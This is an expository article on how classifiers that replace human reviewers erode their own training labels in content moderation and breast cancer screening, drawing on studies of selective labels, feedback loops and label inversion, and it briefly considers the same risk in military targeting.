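# How automation reduces human labels in content moderation and medical imaging, and what this implies for military targeting

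## How human decisions train classifiers that later replace them

Social media platforms and breast cancer screening programmes both sort very large numbers of items, most of them harmless, to find the few that matter. People used to do all the sorting. A moderator decided whether a reported post broke the rules, and a radiologist looked at a mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) and decided whether to call the woman back for tests. Each decision left a record, and engineers later trained software on these records. Such software is called a classifier, a model that assigns an item to a category, usually by giving it a score. The answer attached to an item ("violating" or "not violating", "cancer" or "no cancer") is its label.

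Once a classifier performs well enough, its owner lets it decide many cases alone, so people make fewer of the decisions that the next classifier would learn from. *Meta quiere moderar el 90% del contenido de sus redes con IA* (RedUSERS, 2026) raises this problem for Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. Meta's models learn from moderators' past decisions. As the company gives up human moderation, it loses this source of training data, while what people post keeps changing.

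### A post

*QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021), a paper by Facebook staff on simulating the company's review queues, describes how reviewers' decisions become labels. When a user reports a post as hate speech, the report creates a "job", a reviewing task that carries the post's language, region and suspected violation. A classifier can also create a job without a user's report. The job joins a queue of similar ones until a reviewer with the right skills opens it and marks the post as benign, passes it to a colleague, or takes action such as removing it. Facebook keeps the outcome as a label, alongside the classifier's score and the time the reviewer took. These labels are by-products of enforcement, but Facebook also sets aside part of its reviewers' time to label content for training.

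Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until posts that reviewers judged violating tend to get high scores and the rest low ones. Meta (2022) explains that a new model may start with low confidence, so review teams make the final call, and the technology learns "from each human decision" and grows more accurate over thousands of them. Meta makes a broader claim on a page updated in November 2024, that it uses every reviewer decision to train its technology. Meta does not disclose on either page how many decisions enter a given training set, or how it weighs a hurried decision against a careful one.

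A classifier's score has no effect until someone attaches a rule to it. At Meta, one model predicts whether a post is, say, hate speech, and a separate enforcement system deletes it, demotes it or sends it to human reviewers. The rule is usually a threshold. In *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, Lykouris and Weng (2024) describe existing practice as a pair of thresholds on a post's expected harmfulness. The platform removes posts above the upper threshold, leaves up posts below the lower one, and sends those in between to reviewers. The reasoning is that reviewers' limited time is most useful where they are most likely to overturn the automatic decision, which is where expected harm is close to the line between removing a post and keeping it. Lykouris and Weng cite Facebook figures from spring 2023 of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or about four million posts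 per reviewer per month.

Triage means using a classifier's score to decide which cases people see, how many people see them, or in what order. A case is flagged when its score passes the threshold, so that the system acts on it or sends it to a person. The cases withheld from people depend on which posts the model screens. *Reliable Decision from Multiple Subtasks through Threshold Optimization* (2022) describes a model that screens posts users have reported, filters out the clearly harmful ones and leaves the rest to moderators. A model that screens all new posts skips the clearly harmless ones instead. Moderators therefore stop labelling the most blatant violations in the first case and posts that look safe in the second.

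In August 2020, two Facebook directors announced in *How We Review Content* (King and Gotimer) that the company would use automation first for all types of violation, as it had long done for spam. Reviewers would see fewer low-severity reports about posts with little reach, and would spend more time on appeals and on training and measuring the automated systems. The directors acknowledged that AI relies on a large amount of training data from human reviews.

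### A mammogram

In medical imaging, unlike moderation, the loop includes a test of whether the person was right. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske et al., 2026) followed 15,356 women through a German screening unit. Two radiologists independently graded each mammogram on BI-RADS, a standard scale on which 4 and 5 mean suspicious. If either gave a 4 or 5, the two readers and a programme director met to decide whether to recall the woman for more imaging and perhaps a biopsy. A case counted as positive if tissue analysis confirmed cancer, and as negative if the work-up found no malignancy or if nobody recommended a work-up.

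Tissue analysis is the reference standard here, meaning the best available evidence of the true answer. It confirms every positive label but very few of the negative ones. For most women, "no cancer" means only that no reader saw a reason to look further. The study shows that such labels can be wrong, because Lehnen and colleagues also used Transpara, a commercial AI program, as a third reader. Following up the radiologists' suspicions found 105 cancers, and following up mammograms flagged by the software found ten more. Without the software, those ten mammograms would have been archived as negative until the cancer was found in a later screening round or as an interval cancer, meaning one diagnosed after a normal result and before the next scheduled screening.

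A moderator's label has less evidence behind it. Another reviewer may disagree, or the user may appeal, but that only compares one judgement with another. Lykouris and Weng assume in their model that a reviewer observes a post's true harm, which simplifies the mathematics but overstates how reliably reviewers can judge harm.

Archives of past readings made programs like Transpara possible. Alström, Bjerkén and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the robustness of AI lesion risk scores at different exposure settings*, point out that screening has produced a huge number of digital mammograms with radiologists' assessments on file. Transpara's version 1.7 was trained on more than 200,000 mammograms, over 10,000 of them showing biopsy-proven cancers, along with earlier cases that readers had missed. It scores suspicious regions from 1 to 100 and converts the highest into an exam score from 1 to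 10. According to *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness*, scores of 1 to 7 count as low risk, 8 and 9 as intermediate and 10 as elevated, and the calibration puts roughly a tenth of exams at each score.

In the German study, 1,223 exams reached the threshold score of 10. They included 102 of the 115 known cancers, a sensitivity (the share of actual positives that a reader or program catches) of 88.7%. Specificity (the share of actual negatives that it correctly passes) was about 93%, calculated from the study's counts. Both figures leave out any cancer that the radiologists and the software all missed, so the sensitivity is probably somewhat too high.

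Even so, only about one in twelve flagged exams was a cancer, because the base rate, the share of items in a set that are truly positive, was 0.75%. With the same sensitivity and specificity but a base rate of 5%, close to the proportion of cancers in Transpara's training set, nearly four in ten flagged exams would be cancers. Content moderation looks for even rarer targets. Makhijani and colleagues cite Facebook's estimate that hate speech violating its rules made up 0.10 to 0.11% of content views, rather than of posts, in the third quarter of 2020.

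### What "fewer human labels" can mean

The phrase covers several kinds of loss, and a remedy for one may leave the others as they were.

The most obvious effect of automation is to reduce the number of human labels. A platform that halves its reviewing hours gets roughly half the labels. This may matter less than it sounds. Meta argues on its 2024 page that reviewers used to spend most of their time on user reports, many of them trivial or clearly within the rules, and that many of the resulting decisions did little to improve its technology. Meta has an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible because another label on an obvious case improves a mature classifier very little.

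Labels can also be missing for a whole class of cases. When people judge only what the classifier flags, unflagged posts get no human label, and the labelled set no longer represents all posts. Statisticians call this selective labels, and Lykouris and Weng call it selective sampling. A platform could double its reviewers and still have no labels for posts below the lower threshold. An audit sample addresses this by having people label cases drawn at random, with known probabilities, whatever the classifier's score. Medicine had a form of this problem before AI. Under double reading, every mammogram gets a human label, but only the women whom readers recall get anything close to the reference standard.

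Human labels are also not always independent of the software. In MASAI, a large Swedish trial of AI in screening, the software marked suspicious findings for the radiologists, according to Lund University, so a label from such a reading is partly the radiologist's and partly the software's. If radiologists show automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion when it is wrong, the next model would train on its predecessor's mistakes, recorded as human judgments. Lehnen and colleagues kept their radiologists blind to the AI results during the initial readings and showed them the results in the consensus meeting, so their study produced independent grades and AI-influenced recall decisions for the same women.

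Finally, the people who remain may be deskilled, meaning that they have lost some of their unaided ability after a period of working with automation. In Meta's more optimistic account, reviewers now concentrate on severe, viral, nuanced and novel content, where people tend to decide better than technology. They could become very good at that and still get worse at judging ordinary posts. A platform can check for this with a gold set, a small collection of items with carefully verified labels used to test reviewers or models, but the test can reveal a decline only on the kinds of case in the set.

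### Label drift, base rates and inputs

A classifier that performed well last year may perform badly now for reasons other than a shortage of labels, and three of these reasons are easy to confuse.

Label drift occurs when the label an item would receive changes over time. Meta's policies evolve with its products, social norms and language, so a post that a reviewer correctly passed some years ago may break today's rules, leaving its stored label out of date. Replacing the labeller can have the same effect. In *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller language models, rated about 1.25 million comments posted under news articles and flagged 22.3% of them as toxic. It flagged 65% of the comments that humans had labelled toxic and 19% of the others, which implies that humans had labelled about 8% of all the comments toxic. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0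 at chance level and 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.25. Part of the disagreement arises because Haiku flags more comments overall, which a different threshold could reduce. If a platform switched from the human labels to Haiku's without changing the threshold, the share of comments labelled toxic would nearly triple.

A change in the base rate alters how many items of each kind arrive, but not the correct label for each item. During a coordinated harassment campaign, for example, more posts are abusive. Such a change can cause label drift, because a reviewer who sees mostly violations may begin to judge borderline posts differently.

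Inputs can change even when the labels and the base rate do not. Alström and colleagues showed this with a phantom, a plastic model of a breast containing a lesion that radiologists considered highly suspicious. They X-rayed it repeatedly at different settings and ran the images through Transpara. The lesion's average score dropped at the lowest exposures because the images were noisy. Even five exposures at one typical clinical setting produced scores from 33 to 56. A clinic that recalibrated its X-ray machines could therefore change which cases Transpara flags without any change in its patients.

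Any of these could explain a rise in flagged cases. Depending on the cause, the fix is to relabel old items, change the threshold, or attend to the equipment. Identifying the cause usually requires new human labels on cases that the classifier did not choose.

### How much human reading a design removes

The mildest design only reorders cases. Meta ranks posts for review by severity, how fast they are spreading and how likely they are to break the rules. Every post would still get a human label if reviewers reached the end of the queue, but they often cannot. Makhijani and colleagues note that strict ranking can leave a low-priority queue with no reviews at all. With too few reviewers, reordering therefore works like a cutoff that nobody chose, below which posts get no human label.

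Screening programmes can instead remove the second reader. In MASAI, the AI's risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram. Alström and colleagues report that Stockholm and Copenhagen have moved from double reading to a single radiologist with access to AI. Every image still gets a human label, but those read by one radiologist no longer get a second opinion, which could reveal errors through disagreement. In the German data, an average radiologist alone caught 88 of the 115 cancers, while a pair caught 105.

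A more drastic design removes all human reading of low-risk cases. *Deep Learning in Breast Cancer Imaging* describes a retrospective Swedish study from 2020 that assigned women whose scores fell below a "rule-out" threshold to a stream with no radiologist. The results suggested that software could halve the workload. Radiologists had already read those mammograms, so the researchers could check what the software would have missed. A clinic that adopted the design would stop producing the readings needed to repeat the check. The design can cover a large share of cases. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, a 2026 evidence review, cites a sample of more than half a million chest X-rays in which AI alone could settle 54.8%.

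In content moderation, language models can also replace human reviewers, and Meta began to do this more widely in 2026. Older classifiers left the uncertain cases to people, and human labels are most informative in those cases. A language model can decide them too. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that Meta trained its models partly on reviewers' past decisions in appeals, which are some of the most carefully considered labels a platform has. If Meta stores the new model's decisions in the same field as the old human ones, the supply of labels will not appear to have shrunk.

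### Why the question arises for targeting

A similar loop could form in military targeting. Officers and analysts decide whether a person, vehicle or building is a lawful target, and their files are an obvious source of labels. If a military trains a model on those files and then uses its scores to choose which candidates officers examine, analysts may stop building cases from raw intelligence before anyone has proposed an answer, which is the work that produced the files. Officers might still approve or reject each candidate, but the decisions added to the archive would be about cases the model had selected, made with its score on the screen. An officer's past decision is also a judgment, closer to a moderator's ruling than to a biopsy result, and a strike can destroy the evidence that would have shown whether the decision was right.

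## What theory and simulation predict when only flagged cases are labelled

Selective labels arise when an earlier decision determines which outcomes can be observed. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), by Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues, uses bail as an example. A judge can find out whether a defendant would return for his court date only by releasing him. A researcher testing prediction software therefore has outcomes only for released defendants, who are not a random sample. Judges may also have chosen whom to release for reasons missing from the file, such as how defendants behaved in the courtroom.

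Lakkaraju and colleagues propose a method called contraction, which relies on some judges being more lenient than others. The researcher starts with the defendants a lenient judge released and has the software jail the riskiest of them, on paper, until the release rate matches a stricter judge's. She then compares the rate at which the remaining defendants missed court with the rate among those the stricter judge released. The comparison is fair if courts assign cases to judges more or less at random. Contraction doesn't work for content moderation with a single threshold, because every post goes through the same classifier and there is no second, more cautious one that sent a wider range of posts for review.

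### Measured and true sensitivity in a million posts

Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. Few patients with a negative screening result go on to have a biopsy or other definitive test, so a study that counts only patients who had one misses most of the false negatives and makes the screening test look more sensitive than it is.

Suppose a platform receives 1,000,000 posts, of which 10,000 break its rules. Its classifier flags 20,000 posts, and 8,000 of those flags are right.

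| | Violating | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8,000 | 12,000 | 20,000 |
| Not flagged | 2,000 | 978,000 | 980,000 |
| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

In this simplified example, reviewers look only at the flagged posts and judge each one correctly. They find 8,000 violations, all of which the classifier caught, so its measured sensitivity is 100%. But there are 10,000 violations among all the posts, so its true sensitivity is 80%.

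Labelling only flagged posts overstates sensitivity but understates specificity. The classifier correctly passes 98.8% of harmless posts, but reviewers see only the harmless posts it wrongly flags, so measured specificity is zero. An engineer would notice at once that zero is absurd, but a sensitivity of 100% is easier to believe. Reviewers do correctly find that 40% of flags are right.

Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published the standard correction in 1983. It needs some checked cases on both sides of the threshold. Let F be the number of flagged items and p the share of checked flagged items that are violations. Let U be the number of unflagged items and q the share of checked unflagged items that are violations. Then:

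corrected sensitivity = (F × p) / (F × p + U × q)

F × p estimates the number of violations the classifier caught, and U × q estimates the number it missed. If reviewers also label an audit sample of 1% of the unflagged posts, they should find about 20 violations among 9,800. That puts q at about 0.2%, so the estimated share of violations caught is 8,000 / (8,000 + 2,000), or 80%. If they check no unflagged posts, they cannot estimate q or the share of violations caught.

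The correction assumes that, among items with the same recorded data, whether someone checked an item is unrelated to its true label. If the flag is the only recorded data, the checked unflagged posts must be representative of all unflagged posts. If reviewers check some languages more than others, an analyst can estimate the missed violations separately for each language and add them up.

User complaints would break the assumption. Suppose users report 9,800 unflagged posts, and 490 of them, or 5%, are violations. The formula would then estimate 49,000 missed violations and a sensitivity of 14%, although the true sensitivity is still 80%. The formula can also overestimate sensitivity. If the missed violations are in private groups whose members approve of them, nobody complains, so q comes out near zero and sensitivity looks perfect again. The analyst cannot tell from the checked posts alone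 which of these has happened.

### What retraining does with the missing posts

The platform now wants to train a new classifier on these reviews and must decide how to handle the 980,000 posts without a human label.

The training set can leave out the unlabelled posts. It then holds 20,000 posts, 40% of them violations, although violations make up only 1% of posts overall. Leaving out the unlabelled posts need not distort the new model's scores for posts like those in the set. If the old classifier flagged posts based only on content that the new model also receives, posts with the same content are equally likely to be violations whether or not they have labels.

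The new model has learned to separate real violations from false alarms, but its training data included no ordinary posts, such as recipes or football scores. If it wrongly flagged just 2% of the posts that the old classifier passed, the review queue would grow by about 19,600 posts and nearly double. The training data also leaves out the 2,000 violations that the old classifier missed. Keeping older training data, from when people reviewed a wider range of posts, would reduce both problems for as long as that data stays relevant.

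Counting the unflagged posts as harmless mislabels only 0.2% of them, but those 2,000 posts are a fifth of all violations. If they were a random fifth, the damage would be slight. Every kind of violation would look 20% less likely than it is, but the ranking of posts would stay the same, and a lower threshold would compensate.

The missed violations are not a random sample. The old classifier scored them low, perhaps because they are sarcastic or in a language it handles badly, and the new model is trained on them as examples of acceptable posts. Suppose, for illustration, that each retrained model loses a fifth of the violations its predecessor caught. The number caught falls from 8,000 to 6,400 and then to 5,120, while measured sensitivity stays at 100%. The platform would see only that it was finding fewer violations, which it could easily mistake for better behaviour by its users.

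A new kind of violation that the model always scores low is even harder to detect. Suppose some users adopt a coded phrase for threats, and 5,000 such posts appear next month on top of the usual 10,000 violations. True sensitivity drops from 80% to 53%, but the review queue still contains 20,000 flags, of which 40% are correct. If the platform ignores unflagged posts, the phrase never enters its training set, and if it counts them as harmless, its next model is trained on 5,000 threats labelled as harmless.

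Human diagnosis can have the same problem. *Feedback Loop Failure Modes in Medical Diagnosis* describes how studies of diagnosed cases shape doctors' understanding of a disease, which then shapes whom they diagnose next. Forms of the disease that doctors seldom recognise will therefore be scarce in those studies, so doctors have little chance to learn about them.

### Selection can also make a classifier look worse

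In the million-post example, the classifier looks better than it is. *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen, 2022) shows that missing labels can make a classifier look either better or worse than it is, depending on which ones are missing.

The simulation used 10,000 artificial cases and a model that gave the exact probability of a positive label for each. The model's true sensitivity and specificity were both 75%. Its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, was 0.84, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. Some of the labels were then hidden according to different rules, and the same model was measured again on the cases that still had labels.

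| Which cases had labels | Measured sensitivity | Measured AUROC | Share of flags correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random half | 75% | 0.84 | 75% |
| Mostly hard cases, near the threshold | 63% | 0.68 | 63% |
| Mostly easy cases, far from the threshold | 85% | 0.91 | 85% |
| All negatives, half of the positives | 75% | 0.84 | 61% |

When selection depended only on the model's inputs, as in the rows for hard and easy cases, the predicted probabilities still matched the observed frequencies. Checking only this match, known as calibration, would therefore reveal nothing wrong. When selection depended on the true answer, estimates of sensitivity and AUROC remained reliable, but estimates of calibration did not. With half of the positives hidden, a perfectly calibrated model appeared to overestimate the risk.

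Content moderation often resembles the table's row for hard cases. Under the two thresholds that Lykouris and Weng describe, reviewers see only the posts scored between them, where the classifier is uncertain. A platform that evaluated its classifier only on reviewers' decisions would probably underestimate how well the classifier separates violations from harmless posts. The platform also wouldn't know how many violations scored below the lower threshold.

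Corbin and colleagues then used records from Stanford's hospitals and clinics to train three models, with 60,000 test orders for each. The models predicted whether a blood test (hematocrit, troponin I or sodium) would come back abnormal. The researchers imagined an alert that would spare patients needless blood draws by suggesting that doctors skip a test when its result was nearly certain. If doctors comply, only the harder cases get labels. In the simulation, AUROC on the remaining tests was as much as 20% below its true value, which might lead a hospital to scrap a tool that was working well.

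They propose withholding some alerts at random, say 5%, so that doctors order those tests as usual. Each of these results then counts 20 times, to stand in for the tests that doctors skipped. This recovered the true AUROC at every setting they tried, though the estimates became noisier as they withheld fewer alerts. The same weighting reproduces the answer in the million-post example, where the 20 violations in the 1% audit sample count 100 times each, for a total of 2,000.

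The simulation assumes that every alert stops a test. It includes only tests that doctors had ordered, so it doesn't cover patients whom nobody thought to test. Corbin and colleagues did not retrain their models, so their results concern only measurement.

### When wrong predictions become labels

The calculations so far assume that reviewers correctly label every case they see. Reviewers with automation bias would confirm some of the classifier's mistakes. In the extreme case, they would approve every flag in the million-post example and record 20,000 violations, 12,000 of them false. The false labels would outnumber the true ones because harmless posts are so common, even though the classifier wrongly flags only 1.2% of them.

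Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated a medical version in which a wrong prediction can cause the outcome it predicted. A model predicts which intensive care patients will die. If it wrongly predicts death and doctors believe it, they may replace treatment with palliative care, and the patient dies, so the hospital's records show the prediction as correct.

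One simulation used the intensive care records of 31,269 patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, about one in ten of whom died. It trained a model and set the threshold so that the model wrongly flagged 20% of survivors. In the next batch of records, it changed the label of each wrongly flagged survivor to "died", retrained the model on the result, and repeated the cycle.

When simulated doctors always trusted the model, its false positive rate kept climbing over 50 updates, but its AUROC hardly changed. AUROC depends only on how a model ranks patients, and the ranking stayed roughly the same while the model predicted death for more of the patients who survived. A hospital that tracked only AUROC would have missed the rise in false positives.

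A second experiment followed the records year by year and compared an updated model with one frozen after 1997. The updated model did much better when the labels were clean, but the frozen model did better under the feedback loop.

Adam and colleagues call this a worst-case analysis. In the basic version, every false alarm leads to a death. They also simulated doctors who sometimes overrode the model, and the false positive rate rose more slowly. The experiment shows what retraining does once predictions corrupt the labels in this way, but not how often real doctors would let that happen.

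The same group's follow-up, *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (2022), adds datasets on income and credit risk. It assumes in most experiments that a false positive always changes the label, but the results apply equally if false negatives change it instead, as when a platform records unflagged posts as harmless.

The researchers also tried to find the corrupted labels afterwards, for instance by checking whether removing a case from training improved the model. On the credit data, none of their methods did better than chance. These labels match the predictions of the model that produced them, which probably makes them harder to spot than random mistakes. A silent trial, in which a hospital runs a model without showing doctors the output, cannot reveal the problem either, because the loop begins only when someone acts on a prediction.

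Adam and colleagues (2020) suggest comparing, before and after deployment, the share of recorded positives that the model had predicted. A sharp rise is a possible warning sign, because although the model may have improved, its predictions may instead have started to produce the labels.

### Reports that no person checks

Generative models can go further and write the record themselves. He, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, trained a model to write radiology reports from 9,781 real chest X-rays, then trained each later generation on the previous generation's reports. Every generation received the same real images, but after the first, no model learned from a report that a person had written or checked.

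The main measure, false reassurance, rose from 13.3% to 40.3% over four generations. It counted reports of "no acute findings" when the X-ray showed serious disease. The reports' vocabulary shrank from 8,186 words to 94, and by the end fewer than 1% of reports were unique. The models had come to repeat a few stock phrases that were usually safe to write because most findings are uncommon.

He and colleagues restarted each generation from the same original model, so the decline came from the data and not from repeated training. The experiment therefore shows clearly what happens without human verification, but it is a poor guide to what would happen in a hospital where radiologists correct drafts and older human reports stay on file. It also used written reports, which can lose variety in ways that a yes-or-no label cannot.

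Some of the results are hard to reconcile. In one analysis, detection of pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) falls from 82% to 30%. In another, the last generation reports pneumothorax in 95% of images but also classifies 95% of images as normal. The overall drift towards stock reports is better supported than the figures for individual diseases.

### When correct predictions spoil the labels

A model can damage its future training data without making any mistakes. Suppose it correctly warns that a patient is likely to die, doctors step in, and the patient lives. The record now links a dangerous set of test results with survival. Vaid, Sawant and colleagues call this a label inversion in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (2022). They simulated it with the records of 130,000 intensive care patients from the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York and from Beth Israel.

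In the first scenario, they divided the Beth Israel records into ten periods and, after each period, retrained a model that predicts death. They varied the share of correct warnings that led doctors to prevent a death. They also relabelled 1% of correctly predicted survivors as deaths, to represent patients whom doctors neglected because of a low score. After each retraining, they reset the threshold to keep sensitivity at 90%, so any loss of accuracy showed up as lower specificity.

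Even when only 5% of correct warnings prevented a death, one round of retraining cut AUROC from 0.82 to 0.74 and specificity from 0.44 to 0.27. That 39% relative loss in specificity comes from a single period in which even the unaffected model did poorly. Averaged over all retrainings, specificity fell from 0.60 to 0.48, and to 0.41 when half of the correct warnings prevented a death. Most of the decline came in the first two or three rounds.

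When a hospital uses several models, one can spoil the labels for another. In the second scenario, a model warned of kidney injury, which often precedes death. Of 1,074 deaths in the data for a new mortality model, 404 followed a kidney injury. If half of the correct kidney warnings worked, 185 of those deaths became survivals in the record, and the new model's specificity fell from 0.63 to 0.54.

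The third scenario ran both models at once. When doctors act on one model's warning, they change the patient's condition, so the other model's prediction may no longer apply. This had little effect when doctors acted on a tenth of warnings. When they acted on three quarters, the share of predictions that were both valid and correct fell from 0.45 to 0.33 for kidney injury and from 0.49 to 0.35 for death.

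ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports similar ranges for the study's published version. Specificity fell by 9% to 39% after one retraining and by 8% to 15% in the later mortality model. Running two models together cut effective accuracy by 1% to 28%.

Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025), in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, tried to measure how often warnings change outcomes, which Vaid and colleagues had to assume. They studied CHARTwatch, a model that has warned doctors about deteriorating patients at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto since 2020. They surveyed clinicians and reviewed patients' charts for 100 consecutive alerts, then simulated retraining with rates based on what they found.

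In the setting closest to the hospital's experience, about one warning in ten prevented a bad outcome. Each retraining reduced AUROC by less than 2%, although the losses added up over time. Vaid and colleagues found a much larger loss, although the rate of prevention here was twice their lowest. The two teams used different patients and models, so it is hard to say which difference matters most. A hospital would be unwise to rely on either figure without running the simulation on its own data.

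*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2021) shows mathematically that a new risk score is miscalibrated when it replaces one that doctors already act on. Suppose a group of patients has a 30% risk without treatment, and the old score prompts a treatment that halves it. A new model trained on their records predicts a 15% risk. If doctors switch to the new score and stop treating the group because 15% seems low, the risk goes back to 30%.

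Vaid and colleagues point out that label inversion does not affect purely diagnostic models, because treatment cannot change what a patient already had at the time of the scan. This applies to mammography, and moderation is similar because removing a post does not change whether it broke the rules. The larger dangers for these classifiers are cases that nobody labels and classifier mistakes that reviewers confirm. Inversion matters when a platform predicts future events, such as which user will post abuse next week, and acts on the prediction.

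### An accurate model that harms patients

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a case in which accuracy rises while patients do worse, so a hospital would see no drop in accuracy to alert it that something was wrong.

A hospital gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer and wants to spare some of them the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, and continues treating only the patients with the best outlook, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws it from the patients it would have helped.

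A hypothetical example shows why the model then looks better. Suppose 100 patients have fast-growing tumours and 100 have slow-growing ones. Of those with fast-growing tumours, 40 survive six months with radiotherapy and 20 survive without it. Of those with slow-growing tumours, 70 survive six months either way.

| | Fast-growing: survivors | Slow-growing: survivors | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model, everyone treated | 40 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 0.65 |
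| After the model, only slow-growing treated | 20 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 0.75 |

Twenty more people die, and the model becomes better at distinguishing survivors from those who die, because using it has widened the gap between the two groups.

van Amsterdam and colleagues define a model as self-fulfilling if its AUROC stays the same or rises once doctors use it, and as harmful if some group of patients fares worse than under the old policy. They prove that a model can be both. The meaning of a rise in AUROC depends on what doctors did before. If they used to treat everyone and now treat only patients with a good outlook, as in the example, a rise indicates harm. If they used to treat no one, the same rise indicates benefit.

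A good model can also appear to fail. When doctors use a model to find high-risk patients and treat them successfully, those patients no longer do much worse than everyone else, and AUROC falls. A hospital that judged the model by AUROC alone might withdraw it even though it was helping patients.

Checking calibration does not solve this, because a model that saved lives would also fail the check. In the example, the model would have predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 20% survive after deployment, so the check would catch the change. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model which is well calibrated both before and after deployment has either left treatment unchanged or changed it only where treatment makes no difference.

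Their proofs cover a simple case with one yes-or-no patient characteristic, an old policy of treating everyone or no one, and no retraining. The proofs establish that the harm is possible, and the numerical experiments produce it without extreme treatment effects, but neither shows how common it is in hospitals. They argue that the best way to find out whether a particular model causes this harm is to give it to some randomly chosen clinicians and compare their patients' outcomes with those of the other clinicians' patients.

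### Conditions under which the loop does little harm

Despite these simulations, retraining a model in use can be justified. A model that is never retrained becomes outdated, and in several of the results the feedback loop does little damage.

Missing labels matter much less if the correct label eventually becomes known regardless of what the classifier decided. In breast screening, a cancer registry can later reveal many of the cancers that both radiologists and software missed. Content platforms have no equivalent, because nothing later reveals a violation that nobody noticed.

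Wrong labels do less damage when they are few relative to clean ones. In one of Adam and colleagues' 2020 tests, a model first trained on 100 clean cases began with a 5% false positive rate, which rose to 25% after 40 new cases. A model first trained on 1,000 clean cases was still at 5.1% after 440 new ones.

Keeping the original data also helps. Adam and colleagues found in 2022 that frequent updates did no more harm than occasional ones if each update included all earlier records. When they discarded older records as new ones came in, frequent updates did noticeably more harm because corrupted labels made up a growing share of the remaining data.

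When the threshold was set to give an initial false positive rate of 20%, a neural network with four hidden layers deteriorated much faster than logistic regression because it could memorise the wrong labels. Standard techniques that discourage memorising slowed the decline. At 10%, model complexity made no clear difference.

Engineers often choose the threshold that maximises F1, a score that balances sensitivity against the share of flags that are correct. On the intensive care data, this gave a false positive rate of 19%. A threshold that cut the rate to 9% produced a better model over the following years. Correcting a random half of the errors worked even better than halving them by moving the threshold. This suggests that reviewers who sometimes overrule the classifier improve later models more than one would expect from the number of errors they correct.

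Another approach is to exclude from training any case that a prediction may have influenced. In the 2020 simulation, discarding every new case the model had flagged worked almost as well as knowing which labels were false. Colacci and colleagues also found that removing possibly affected outcomes may help, but Vaid and colleagues found that similar measures repaired only part of the damage.

A moderation platform could hardly use this remedy. In the million-post example, discarding the flagged posts would leave the platform with no human labels. Its engineers would need to know which labels reviewers had reached independently, and keep those.

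Human-written reports in the training data protect models that learn from generated reports. He and colleagues tested this with a small language model and 5,000 reports per generation. They measured perplexity on real reports, which is lower when a model predicts the text better. After four generations, perplexity was 211.5 with no human-written reports in the training data, 8.2 when a quarter were human-written and 6.2 when three quarters were. Increasing the number of machine-written reports to 25,000 raised perplexity to 346.6.

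He and colleagues suggest that half to three quarters of the data, or more, may need to be real to preserve both the language of reports and the quality of generated X-ray images. But the first quarter of real data brought most of the improvement in perplexity, so a hospital would still gain a lot from having people write some of its reports, even if it cannot afford to have them write most.

None of these measures produces a label for a new kind of violation that the classifier always scores low. Clean archives predate it, a simpler model has no more examples of it than a complex one, and reviewers who overrule half of the false alarms never see it because it is never flagged. The platform will learn about it only if a person sees such a post for a reason other than its score, such as a random draw or a complaint.

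## Experiments and before-and-after studies on human reviewers

Having people review a random sample of unflagged cases restores the labels lost when they review only flagged ones, but only if they judge the sample as they would have before the classifier was introduced. The classifier changes the mix of cases they see, and its output may be on the screen while they decide. After months of relying on it, they may also be worse at judging cases without it. Any of these changes could cause label drift. Most of the evidence comes from radiology and from psychology laboratories. There are only a few small experiments on content moderators.

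### When the mix of cases changes

People searching for something are more likely to miss it when it is rare. In a simulated baggage check that Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues ran in 2005, the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, where "prevalence" means the base rate. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence that trained radiologists and airport screeners are also susceptible, and that the effect is hard to reduce.

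The evidence on radiologists comes from Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*. They slipped 100 mammograms, half showing cancer, into the normal workload of an American hospital, spread over nine months so that cancers still made up only about 1% of what the radiologists read. None of the 14 radiologists reported recognising a planted case. Six of them later read all 100 in a single laboratory session.

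The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic but 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory, where half the cases were cancers. All six laboratory readers found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic. False alarms rose from 20% of healthy cases in the clinic to 27% in the laboratory, although that difference could be due to chance.

The two settings differed not only in base rate but also in what the readers knew. The laboratory readers knew they were in an experiment and no patient depended on them. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less careful, which would have reduced the measured effect. A cleaner test would be hard to run, because radiologists in a real clinic would notice at once if half of their patients had cancer.

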